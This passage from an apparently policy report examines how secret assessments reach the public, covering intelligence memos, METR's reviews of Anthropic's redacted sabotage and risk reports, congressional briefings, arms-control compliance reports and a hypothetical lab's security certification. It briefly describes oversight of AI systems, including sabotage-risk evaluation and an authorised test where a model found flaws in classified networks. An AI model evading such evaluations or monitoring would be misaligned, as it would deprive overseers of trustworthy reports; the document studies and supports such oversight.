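Officials can also contradict a secret assessment without publishing any summary of it. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, to El Salvador. The law applies to citizens of a hostile country, so it mattered whether Venezuela's government controlled the gang. Reason quotes Trump as saying the gang was acting at the "direction, clandestine or otherwise" of Nicolás Maduro's regime. Newspapers reported that most of the intelligence agencies disagreed. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, replied that leakers had twisted the intelligence to mean the opposite of what it did, and outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

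On 5 May, her office released a redacted memo by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025) had requested it on 25 April. In the memo, dated 7 April, analysts judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States. They allowed that some members of the regime might tolerate or work with it, according to Michigan Public (2025). The FBI partly dissented, accepting the overall judgment but believing that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate, as Common Dreams reported. All of this was readable despite the redactions, so readers could see that even the FBI did not support the president's claim.

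Before the memo's release, Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, wanted some of it rewritten "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. His email of 3 April appears in a timeline in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. The analysts kept their main conclusion. In May, after the release, Gabbard dismissed the council's two top officials. Castro (2025) said in *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials* that she had fired them for telling the truth, while her office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

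The deportees' lawyers soon asked a federal appeals court to consider the memo as evidence, in the *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025). They could not have done that with a newspaper's description of a document that the government said reporters had misread.

### Identical conclusions in 2017

In January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. They said its conclusions were identical to those in the classified version, but that it did not include the full supporting evidence. They also disclosed that the three agencies involved all judged that Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Trump's chances, but differed in their confidence. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

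Later reviewers had access to the classified version, and they have mainly disagreed about whether the evidence justified that one judgment. In 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee found most of the analysis sound but faulted the work on Putin's intentions. In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, with support from both parties, concluded that the assessment was coherent and well constructed, and that the agencies had reasonable grounds for holding different levels of confidence.

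The CIA reopened the question in a review that its director released in July 2025. The agency's own analysts criticised the rushed schedule and the close involvement of agency heads. They found the high confidence in the judgment unjustified, though they did not dispute the credibility of the main secret report behind it. They also revealed that two senior CIA managers for Russia had wanted to drop the judgment before publication. Later that month Gabbard declassified a 2020 report by Republican House staff, who argued that the judgment depended on an unclear sentence fragment. She accused Obama's officials of manufacturing intelligence. Democrats and former officials rejected the accusation and cited the Senate's findings.

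The reviewers even disagree about what the classified text contained. It had an annex summarising the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump that Hillary Clinton's campaign had helped pay for. The Senate committee said the agencies had not used the dossier in the body of the assessment or to support its judgments, but the CIA's reviewers said the main text referred readers to the annex in support of the judgment about Putin's aspirations. Nobody who read only the public version could have known the annex existed. The promise that the public and classified versions had identical conclusions may well have been true, but it covered less than many readers must have assumed.

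### METR's reading of Anthropic's private report

Private assessors have the same difficulty when a company controls the evidence. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly double the earlier pace of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

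METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording did match Anthropic's best guess, but readers who didn't know how close that guess was to the threshold could easily have thought the company was well below it.

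Most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment is redacted. The majority of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis, which METR could publish, gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

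Readers can therefore check that the public evidence is compatible with a doubling, but they can't tell why most of the team settled near the middle of such a wide range. They have to trust METR's judgment on that, and METR wrote that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". They also don't know whether they would have read the hidden evidence the same way, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

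She still learns more than she would from the company's assurance alone. METR controlled its own conclusions and had the right to disclose whether any of them depended significantly on redacted material. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in print. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

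Other people drew conclusions from the redacted text. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the full version, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence, and suggested that Congress subpoena it. He may be right, but a reader who guesses what is behind each redaction can justify almost any conclusion.

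Anthropic argues that giving outside evaluators deep access is the best available substitute for publishing material that could help malicious actors or competitors. This argument is stronger for weight security than for research speed, because a thief could directly use details about security.

### Safeguards, and whether they would have worked

Someone with clearance, who works for neither the agency nor the company, could read both versions and state publicly whether the two agree. METR did this for Anthropic in October 2025. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff compared the redacted and full texts and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether anything hidden affected METR's disagreements with the report. They confirmed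 that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. They also asked for a summary of some hidden evidence about differences between models, and Anthropic added one.

Such a reader would have caught every change in the Iraq table, if the CIA had been willing to wait for her or to publish her objection. She would still have missed the errors in the estimate itself. She couldn't have helped with Tren de Aragua, because the memo had no public version to compare it with. The dispute over the Steele dossier suggests that she should name the passages she compared, since even people who have read the full text can disagree about it.

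Her signature is worth only as much as her willingness to withhold it. Suppose that one summary in five misleads, and that she signs 95% of the faithful ones. If she also signs 60% of the misleading ones, because she is hurried or polite, the chance that a signed summary misleads is:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

That is a modest improvement on 20%. If she signs only 10% of the misleading public versions, the figure falls to about 3%. An agency should therefore choose someone whose next job doesn't depend on the agency.

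A language model could do a first comparison cheaply. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in a draft section of the August report. After 24 minutes the model produced a review with three criticisms, which the company published, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident it could have described in general terms. A company's own model is hardly an independent reader, but an agency could run a model on a classified network to find caveats missing from the public version before a person reviews it.

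**Published dissents** helped in three of the cases. The FBI's dissent made the Tren de Aragua memo more convincing because it showed exactly how far the disagreement went. The NSA's lower confidence in 2017 pointed to the judgment that reviewers were still disputing eight years later. METR's range of 1.3 to three showed readers that they shouldn't treat "twice as fast" as a measurement. A single sentence naming the Air Force, State and Energy objections could have changed how people read the Iraq white paper. But agencies tend to publish only disagreements between agencies, and the objections of the two CIA managers stayed secret until 2025.

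**A count and description of what is missing.** METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, checks the reason given for each and disputes one label. A count alone doesn't show how much the redactions matter, since one blacked-out line could hold the most important fact in a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead states that, except where noted, no redacted material was important to the evaluators' conclusions. Readers need both kinds of statement. Neither would fit the Iraq white paper well, because its editors rewrote sentences instead of blacking them out, which left no gaps to count. An agency that publishes a rewritten summary should state how many findings it left out and what kind they were.

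A duty to correct the public version would have applied to both the white paper, which stood uncorrected while Congress debated, and Gabbard's reply about the leaks, which stood until the memo came out. But it's hard to see who would have enforced it. An agency's staff may have to contradict the president or their own director, and the dismissals at the National Intelligence Council show that they can lose their jobs for it. The outside reader is better placed to speak, if her agreement gives her the right to. She also needs to be quick, since METR's correction of the August report didn't come until November.

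**The agency can fix a date in advance for releasing the full text.** Releasing the Tren de Aragua memo settled the argument over what it said, and took ten days. Few requesters will get the text that quickly. The Iraq releases came too late to affect the vote, and Gabbard chose which of the 2017 records to declassify, and when, while accusing her political opponents of a crime. The timing is less suspicious if the agency sets the date before anyone knows whom the full text will embarrass.

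### What the outside reader signs for Larkmoor

The agency is due to publish its statement on Larkmoor, the invented developer, on 18 December. The outside reader should compare the final text with the classified report on the 17th, after the last edits, because a late change could undo an earlier check. She might sign this:

> I work for neither the agency nor Larkmoor. I have read the full classified report and the final text of this statement. The claim tested, the results, the probabilities and the disagreements about criminal groups are the same in both. The agency left out some evidence about those groups, and I agree that the omission does not change the conclusions. I did not check whether the conclusions are correct. If anyone publicly claims more than this statement supports, I may say so.

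The certificate, like the claim the team tested, covers only criminal groups. If the reader mentioned the withheld estimate of a foreign intelligence service's chances, she would reveal that the agency had one. Her wording should therefore be the same for every lab, as should the agency's.

Suppose one tester thinks a gang has about a 30% chance of reaching the weights through the open weakness, while the rest of the team puts it between 5% and 20%. The agency should print his figure after its own. This takes one sentence, reveals nothing about the cooling contractor, and shows customers that the experts don't all agree.

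The last line of the certificate helps readers check what press offices and politicians say about it. If Larkmoor announced that the government had confirmed SL3, a reader could reply that the team did not test that level. If a cabinet secretary said that the lab was safe from foreign spies, she could reply that this claim is not in the statement. Both replies rely only on public text, so she could give them the same day without asking for clearance.

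The agency should also set a date now for releasing the classified paragraph about the open weakness, for example 30 September 2027, six months after the repair deadline. By then it should be able to publish where the weakness was and how the team used it, but it would still withhold the intelligence and the secret break-in technique. Customers could then check most of what the agency had told them while they still remembered why they had relied on it.

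## Reporting through Congress: certifications and compliance reports

The outside reader needs a special agreement to compare the classified and public versions of the report on Larkmoor, the invented developer. Members of Congress can read many classified reports as part of their job, and they can respond by changing a law or a budget. An agency that has assessed a lab could therefore give Congress the full findings and give the public either a shorter text or only a signed statement that the lab meets some standard.

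### Who in Congress learns the secret, and what they may repeat

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit briefings to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on each committee. Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to access, but their staff do.

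Most of this reporting happens in private. Senator Richard Burr, opening a rare public hearing with the NSA's director in 2015, said the Senate Intelligence Committee typically met in closed session to review classified programmes and protect sources and methods. On 28 April 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) met military commanders in a secure room before taking their public testimony. But closed meetings aren't always classified. Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door demonstration of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and CyberScoop reported that the committee's Democrats still wanted a classified briefing.

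If the NSA had tested Larkmoor, the intelligence committees would have a good claim to hear the results. The 1947 act might not apply if the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had run the test, since the centre isn't an intelligence agency. Congress would then have to pass a separate law requiring it to report.

Members of Congress can't freely repeat the classified information they hear. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection after he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. But members' colleagues can still discipline them or take away their committee seats. Congress also has a slower, formal way to release secrets. Under rules from 1976, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish one. If the president objects in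 writing, the committee can ask the full Senate to decide. The House has a similar rule. President Trump did not object when the House intelligence committee used it in 2018 to release a memo criticising FBI surveillance.

### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said at a banking hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The remark is a useful example of a classified finding about AI reaching the public through a member of Congress, although it was about a model's hacking ability and the government's own networks, not how well Anthropic guards its weights.

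None of the witnesses that day could have confirmed the claim. The witness list in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) has four people, from a trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, and none from the government. Twelve days later an anonymous official gave the Associated Press a weaker account, published in WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

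By then people had spread the quotation online as the NSA's confirmation of a breach. Shashank Joshi, the *Economist* editor who had quoted Warner, said the line had lost crucial context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also described an authorised exercise, not an outside attack. But the corrections differ on what the model attacked. IBTimes UK wrote that the model attacked government networks, while Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* inferred that it attacked replicas, without citing a source who knew.

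Warner gave listeners a result and named his source. He didn't say how many systems the testers included, what access the model started with, or what counted as breaking in. That definition matters because a flaw that an attacker can't exploit is much less serious than an actual entry. Warner used the remark to argue for stronger testing of frontier models before release, and anyone weighing that argument had to take its main evidence on trust.

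The remark was probably better than silence, since it led an official to confirm that the test took place and found flaws quickly. An agreed sentence from the NSA would have been better still, such as (with invented numbers) "In an authorised test on copies of 12 networks, the model found flaws in ten and got into four." That would have shown what the model did without identifying a network or a flaw.

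### The annual arms control compliance report

With the State Department's annual report on arms control treaties, the public doesn't have to depend on one senator's account of a briefing. Under 22 U.S.C. § 2593a, the president must send Congress a report by 15 April each year on how well the United States and other countries keep their agreements. The secretary of state prepares it in consultation with the defence and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the director of national intelligence must concur.

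The report's main text must be unclassified, with classified annexes as appropriate. The department must identify every question about another country's compliance, in public as far as practicable. It must also summarise the intelligence agencies' evidence and conclusions in detail, at least in an annex, which lets legislators compare the public finding with the evidence behind it.

Once a significant issue has appeared in a report, the law also requires the department to discuss it in every later report until the government has resolved it and told Congress how. If the president misses the April deadline, the director of national intelligence must send Congress a separate assessment by 15 June. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, a defence secretary who believes the latest report omits a breach must tell the president, who refers the case to the secretary of state for a review by several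 agencies.

The department grades its findings by its choice of verb. These examples run from the strongest wording to the weakest.

| Wording | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The United States "has determined" that a country is in violation | Russia's banned cruise missile, 2014 |
| The United States "assesses" that a country has a forbidden programme | Russia's biological weapons, 2021 |
| Activities "raise concerns" about compliance | China's biological research, 2021 |

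These terms have no published percentages, unlike the words on ODNI's scale of likelihood, so the reader can rank the findings but can't tell how far apart they are. Changes in wording can still be informative. In January 1984, in an earlier series of reports, the Reagan administration wrote that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" violated a treaty on missile defence, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989, so in that case outsiders eventually learned that the public finding was right.

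### Russia's missile, from a bare charge to a name

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. In its July 2014 compliance report, the State Department charged Russia with violating the ban on possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched cruise missiles in that range. The department didn't name the missile or say where or when Russia had tested it. American officials disclosed more over the next four years, and NATO allies gradually came to support the charge.

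| Date | What American officials disclosed | What NATO said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | A banned cruise missile exists | In September, Russia should return to full compliance with the treaty |
| April 2017 | They had given Russia the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved, but they did not publish these | No joint finding |
| November 2017 | The missile is the 9M729 | In December, a Russian missile raises "serious concerns" |
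| July 2018 | No major new detail | A violation is the "most plausible assessment" |
| November–December 2018 | How Russia had disguised the tests | Russia has violated the treaty |

On 30 November 2018, Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised its missile tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they produced a mobile missile with a forbidden range. After Coats's explanation, other governments could debate a specific method of cheating rather than a general accusation.

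It is hard to say how much the public details changed the allies' minds. Their governments had also received classified briefings, and Dutch ministers told parliament in November 2018 that Dutch intelligence supported the charge. President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, which gave the allies a political reason to show unity. The details probably helped most with European voters and legislators, who hadn't seen the secret evidence.

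Congress acted much sooner. According to the U.S. Code, it passed a law in December 2014 that quoted the State Department's public statement of the violation and required a report within 90 days and briefings every six months. In 2017 it required the director of national intelligence to notify it within 15 days of determining that Russia had developed, tested or deployed a forbidden system. Legislators could also read the annex supporting the public charge, which itself gave little detail.

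Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the Americans named it as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged it but insisted that its range was below 500 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher, which couldn't settle the question of range, and the United States left the treaty that August. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian official told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making the charge, but later evidence of this kind can test a finding from secret sources.

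The finding was also unwelcome to the Obama administration, which published it. The administration wanted further arms reductions with Russia, and the charge made those reductions harder to defend. This may also explain some of the delay between the first tests, which press reports dated to 2008, and the finding.

### The 2019 dispute and the latest edition

In April 2019 the State Department posted its unclassified report and then took it down. Officials told Reuters that the report slanted the evidence about Iran, partly by speculating about what Iran might do in future. The intelligence agencies are supposed to concur in the report, but a true sentence can still mislead if it is placed prominently. The public also can't see who objected, whereas the released memo on Tren de Aragua included the FBI's dissent.

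A fuller version followed in August. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) notes that its chapter on biological weapons profiled several countries, while the 2018 chapter had covered only Russia. In 2020 the department published a summary first and reportedly delayed the full report because of the pandemic. The Center found charges in that summary that had not been in the 2019 report. Readers can make such comparisons because the department covers the same treaties every year. But a new charge could reflect new evidence, a new reading of old evidence or a new policy, and readers often can't tell which from the public text.

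Outsiders can also check officials' looser claims against a regular report. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that Russia was exploiting weak verification rules in New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the compliance report contained no such finding.

The newest public compliance report appears to be the 51-page edition that the U.S. State Department (2025) issued in April 2025. It covers nuclear testing, missile exports, and chemical and biological weapons. If the president sent no report by 15 April 2026, the separate intelligence assessment was due in June, but the law requires only that it be delivered to committees, not that it be published.

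Meanwhile, two senior US State Department officials gave speeches in February 2026 accusing China of a secret nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. They said China had hidden the test by decoupling, a technique that muffles the shock of an explosion, and that a station in the international monitoring network had picked up the signal. Other governments in the network can examine that station's recording themselves, which they couldn't do with an intercepted message. But a recording may not show what caused a small tremor.

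### When policy decides the signature

In a compliance report, officials can discuss a doubtful case at length without resolving it. A certification requires a named official to either sign that a condition is met or decline to sign, and the law may attach a consequence to that decision, such as ending aid. The evidence usually stays secret. An official who knowingly signs a false certification to Congress could be committing a crime, but vague wording makes that hard to prove. The consequence can also pressure the official to sign or refuse regardless of the evidence.

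Pakistan is the best-known example. Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, it could receive American aid and military equipment only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. American intelligence agencies had strong evidence of a weapons programme. But Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to Afghans fighting Soviet troops, and Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certification every year through 1989.

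This was possible because a country with all the parts of a bomb, but no assembled bomb, arguably didn't "possess" one. Reagan warned Congress in 1988 that the judgment might become difficult or impossible to make with any certainty. In October 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and most aid stopped. Policy had changed by then, but officials also had evidence that Pakistan had gone further towards a finished weapon that year. The public couldn't tell how much each had influenced the decision.

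In Iran's case, policy led a president to withhold a certification. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 called for the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was fully carrying out its nuclear deal and had not committed an uncorrected material breach. The president also had to certify that suspending sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had done. The Trump administration certified twice in 2017, then refused in October on the ground of proportionality, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Congress had 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast-track procedure and did not use it. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

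Someone who heard only that the president had refused to certify could easily have thought that inspectors had caught Iran cheating, because Congress had made a single certification cover both a question of fact and a question of policy. A law on AI labs should separate the two, so that an official can report a failure honestly and the president can still decide, under his own name, to keep doing business with the lab.

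### A certification for Larkmoor

No American law requires anyone to certify an AI lab's security. Two 2025 bills on NSA guidance for securing AI, which Congress also addressed in section 6601, offer a format for certifications and compliance reports. The U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) both call for a public version of the final report, an unclassified version for readers such as companies, and an optional classified annex.

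Suppose that Congress passed a law requiring a certification of every frontier developer, with Larkmoor's due on 15 January 2027. The director of the agency that ran the test would sign it, since a cabinet secretary might want to buy Larkmoor's models or punish its executives. She might write:

> I certify that Larkmoor meets the following standard, with the exceptions below. In our latest retest we did not reach any copy of its model weights, and no weakness we know of gives a well-resourced criminal group, without help from an employee, more than a 20% chance of stealing them. One serious weakness is still open, and Larkmoor has promised to close it by 31 March 2027. Most of our testers put the group's chance of stealing the weights through it at 5% to 20%, but one puts it at about 30%. We did not test Larkmoor's other sites or its cloud suppliers, and this standard does not cover attacks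 by states. Allowing for ways in that we may have missed, we put the group's overall chance of success at 20% to 45%. This certification lapses on 31 May 2027, or on 1 April if the weakness is still open. The intelligence committees have received a classified annex, as they do for every developer.

Larkmoor's press office would strongly object to the third paragraph, but without it people would mistake 20% for the whole risk. The tester's dissent matters more here than in the public statement because his figure is above the limit. If the director agreed with him, she would have to refuse to certify, and readers should know that the decision was close.

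The law also has to state what happens if the director does not sign the certification. Federal agencies could not sign new contracts for Larkmoor's models until she certified the company, though existing contracts would continue. She would have to publish whether Larkmoor had failed the standard or she had been unable to tell, because "cannot certify" could mean either. The president could lift the ban for 90 days at a time by publishing a reason, but he could not change her finding. The ban would also apply to any frontier developer that refused a test, because otherwise Larkmoor could have avoided it by keeping the testers out.

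A president could still dismiss a director who was about to refuse. The law could require her to send the committees her draft ten days before the deadline, so that they would notice if a successor signed something different.

The committees would also see an estimate omitted from the public text, that the foreign intelligence service has a roughly even chance of stealing the weights within a year. Members couldn't repeat that estimate in public, but they could call the director into a closed hearing and ask why the government was content to wait until the end of March for the repair.

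## Ratings and public audit reports from inspectors general and the GAO

Few members of Congress who read the classified annex on Larkmoor would have the training to check it. Members usually rely on two kinds of auditor. An inspector general works inside a federal agency and audits it, and the law protects her independence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can examine most federal programmes. Both routinely publish reports on badly protected government computers without explaining how to break into them.

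### How the yearly security ratings work

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an inspector general or outside auditor to evaluate each agency's security programme every year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) works with a council of inspectors general to choose the questions, known as metrics. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) lists 25 metrics, and the Treasury Department's inspector general's office used the same set for a fiscal 2026 review (Treasury OIG, 2026). For each metric, the auditor assigns one of five maturity levels.

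| Level | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Ad hoc | The agency has no formal policy and reacts to problems as they come up |
| 2. Defined | It has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | It follows its policies but lacks measurements of whether they work |
| 4. Managed and measurable | It measures how well its policies work and changes them accordingly |
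| 5. Optimized | It has made good practice routine and regularly updates it as threats change |

OMB considers level 4 effective. An agency at level 3 does what its policies require but can't show that they achieve much. The scale is separate from RAND's, and an agency at level 4 could still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Every year, auditors assess 20 core metrics that cover White House priorities and important controls such as hardware inventories. The other five metrics are supplemental and were introduced in 2025. Three cover governance, one covers whether the agency inventories its data, and one whether it monitors the security of all its equipment.

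The metrics are grouped into ten domains, such as incident response, and the domains into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each domain, the auditor averages the core and supplemental scores separately. In CISA's example, an agency scores 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 on the core metrics for managing risks and assets, an average of 3.6. The overall average is then calculated from the averages for the functions.

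The inspector general doesn't have to round these averages to a level. She also considers penetration tests, recent incidents and progress on earlier recommendations, and may call a programme effective even if it scores below 4, provided she explains why. In CISA's example, she accepts the 3.6 as effective but not a 3.4 for the recover function.

### A perfect-looking average at Larkmoor

Inspectors general don't rate private labs, but suppose an auditor applied the metrics to Larkmoor before its October repairs. The company scores 4 on every core metric. Its excellent committees and policies earn it a 5 on each governance metric, and it gets a 4 for monitoring its equipment. It gets a 1 for its data inventory because it has no formal process for tracking copies of its model weights.

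Core average: (20 × 4) / 20 = 4.0

Supplemental average: (5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 4.0

Both averages reach the level that OMB considers effective, even though the government team opened a stray copy of the weights. The three extra points for governance offset the three missing points for the inventory. Larkmoor would also score 4.0 under a formula OMB tested in 2025, which gives double weight to the most basic metrics, including data inventory. The result also depends on the order of averaging. If the auditor first averaged the supplemental metrics within each function, she would get (5 + 1 + 4) / 3 ≈ 3.3.

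CISA's guidance accidentally illustrates the same problem. Two of its sample tables are meant to show the same agency's supplemental scores, but the detect function has a 4 in one and a 2 in the other. Both tables still list the overall average as 2.8.

An alert inspector general would see Larkmoor's 1 and could refuse to call the company effective, but a customer who saw only the average would have no warning. The Environmental Protection Agency is a milder, real example. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated the agency at level 4 overall for fiscal 2025, with 19 of the 25 metrics at that level, but also found deficiencies in data loss prevention, which means stopping people from copying sensitive data out of the network. That could be the most important control for a lab guarding its weights.

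If officials ever publish a rating for labs, it should show the lowest score among the controls whose failure could let a thief reach the model weights. They should publish that score after the company has fixed the weakness.

### Government-wide results

The latest government-wide results that appear to be public are for fiscal year 2023. They come from an annual report to Congress by the White House (2024), which counts the agencies whose programmes auditors rated effective.

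| Fiscal year | Large agencies rated effective | Smaller agencies rated effective | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 2020 | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| 2021 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 2022 | 8 | 43 | 51 |
| 2023 | 8 | 43 | 51 |

Large agencies do much worse than small ones. GAO counted 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies as ineffective in fiscal 2022. About 60% of agencies of all sizes were effective between 2020 and 2023, according to the inspectors general's council, CIGIE (2024). Agencies scored best on incident response and security training, and worst on supply chains, risk management and system configuration.

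Among the individual results for fiscal 2025, HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* (2026) found the health department's programme ineffective for the sixth year running. HUD OIG put the housing department at level 3, with averages of 3.13 on the core metrics and 2.67 on the supplemental ones. SBA OIG (2026) gave the Small Business Administration the top level for incident response, but FedScoop reported that the agency fell below the federal baseline in the other nine domains. A lender deciding whether to trust that agency with data would learn far more from the ten domain ratings than from their average.

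The public learns much less about the Pentagon, which sends its security data to OMB in a classified scorecard. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) does not apply to national security systems. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG, did publish a copy of a 2025 advisory with a sensitivity marking on each paragraph, which helps officials decide later what else to release. The advisory's successor, *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (DoW OIG, 2026), warns that its findings do not fully represent the department's overall rating. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the public has little way to judge the security of an agency that might hold a lab's most sensitive secrets.

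### Warnings before the 2015 personnel breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept background-check files on people who had applied for security clearances. In November 2014 its inspector general's office, OPM OIG, reported that some security problems had returned after improving in earlier years. Esser (2015), who ran the office's audits, told Congress that 21 systems had been due in 2014 for an authorisation, a thorough check that a system is safe to use. OPM was running 11 of the 21 without a valid authorisation, including two that belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting down unauthorised systems, but OPM kept them running.

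In April 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had been in its network. They had stolen personnel records on 4.2 million people and background-check records on 21.5 million, with some overlap. In its next audit, OPM's inspector general said it had warned for many years of an increased risk of a breach.

The auditors' warnings were correct and specific enough to act on. But the November report came too late to protect the background files, which the intruders had copied that July and August, according to a later House investigation. Earlier audits had raised similar problems, and neither OPM's managers nor Congress had made sure they were fixed. Public reporting did little to change decisions until after the theft.

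The case is also of little use for judging today's ratings, since inspectors general only began rating whole programmes on the five-level scale in 2017. Even a bad rating just before a breach would be weak evidence that ratings predict breaches. In fiscal 2022, inspectors general rated 15 of 23 large civilian agencies ineffective, so an attacker choosing an agency at random would have had a 65% chance of picking one with that rating.

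Nobody appears to have published a study testing whether better-rated agencies later suffer fewer serious incidents. Such a study would be hard to do well. Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, about 10% more than the year before, a rise they generally attributed partly to better detection. A well-run agency may therefore report more incidents than a careless one. Nearly all the incidents were inconsequential or never confirmed, and agencies classed only 11 as major, too few for comparing dozens of agencies.

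The ratings also have problems. GAO criticised OMB's guidance to inspectors general as unclear, and the choice between "effective" and "not effective" as imprecise, so two inspectors general could reach different verdicts on similar programmes. Managers can improve the paperwork without improving security. In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer issued a memo extending authorisations that had expired, so the systems were no longer overdue even though nobody had checked them again. OPM OIG called the agency's handling of authorisations a regression.

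A high rating is not enough to show that thieves would fail without a supporting break-in test, but a low rating is still a good reason to ask an agency what it is doing about its weaknesses.

### How GAO makes a public version

GAO often needs to report on weaknesses that an agency hasn't fixed. It sends a draft to the agency, whose officials review it for factual errors and for information they consider classified or otherwise sensitive. GAO then sends the complete report to the legislators who asked for it and to others allowed to read it. It also writes a public version without the sensitive material.

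GAO normally opens the public version by saying when it issued the restricted report, which agency considered some of the information sensitive, and what kinds of information it has left out. It also says whether the public version has the same objectives and methods. Since 2014 GAO has kept a public list of its restricted reports, so a journalist can see that one exists and ask about it.

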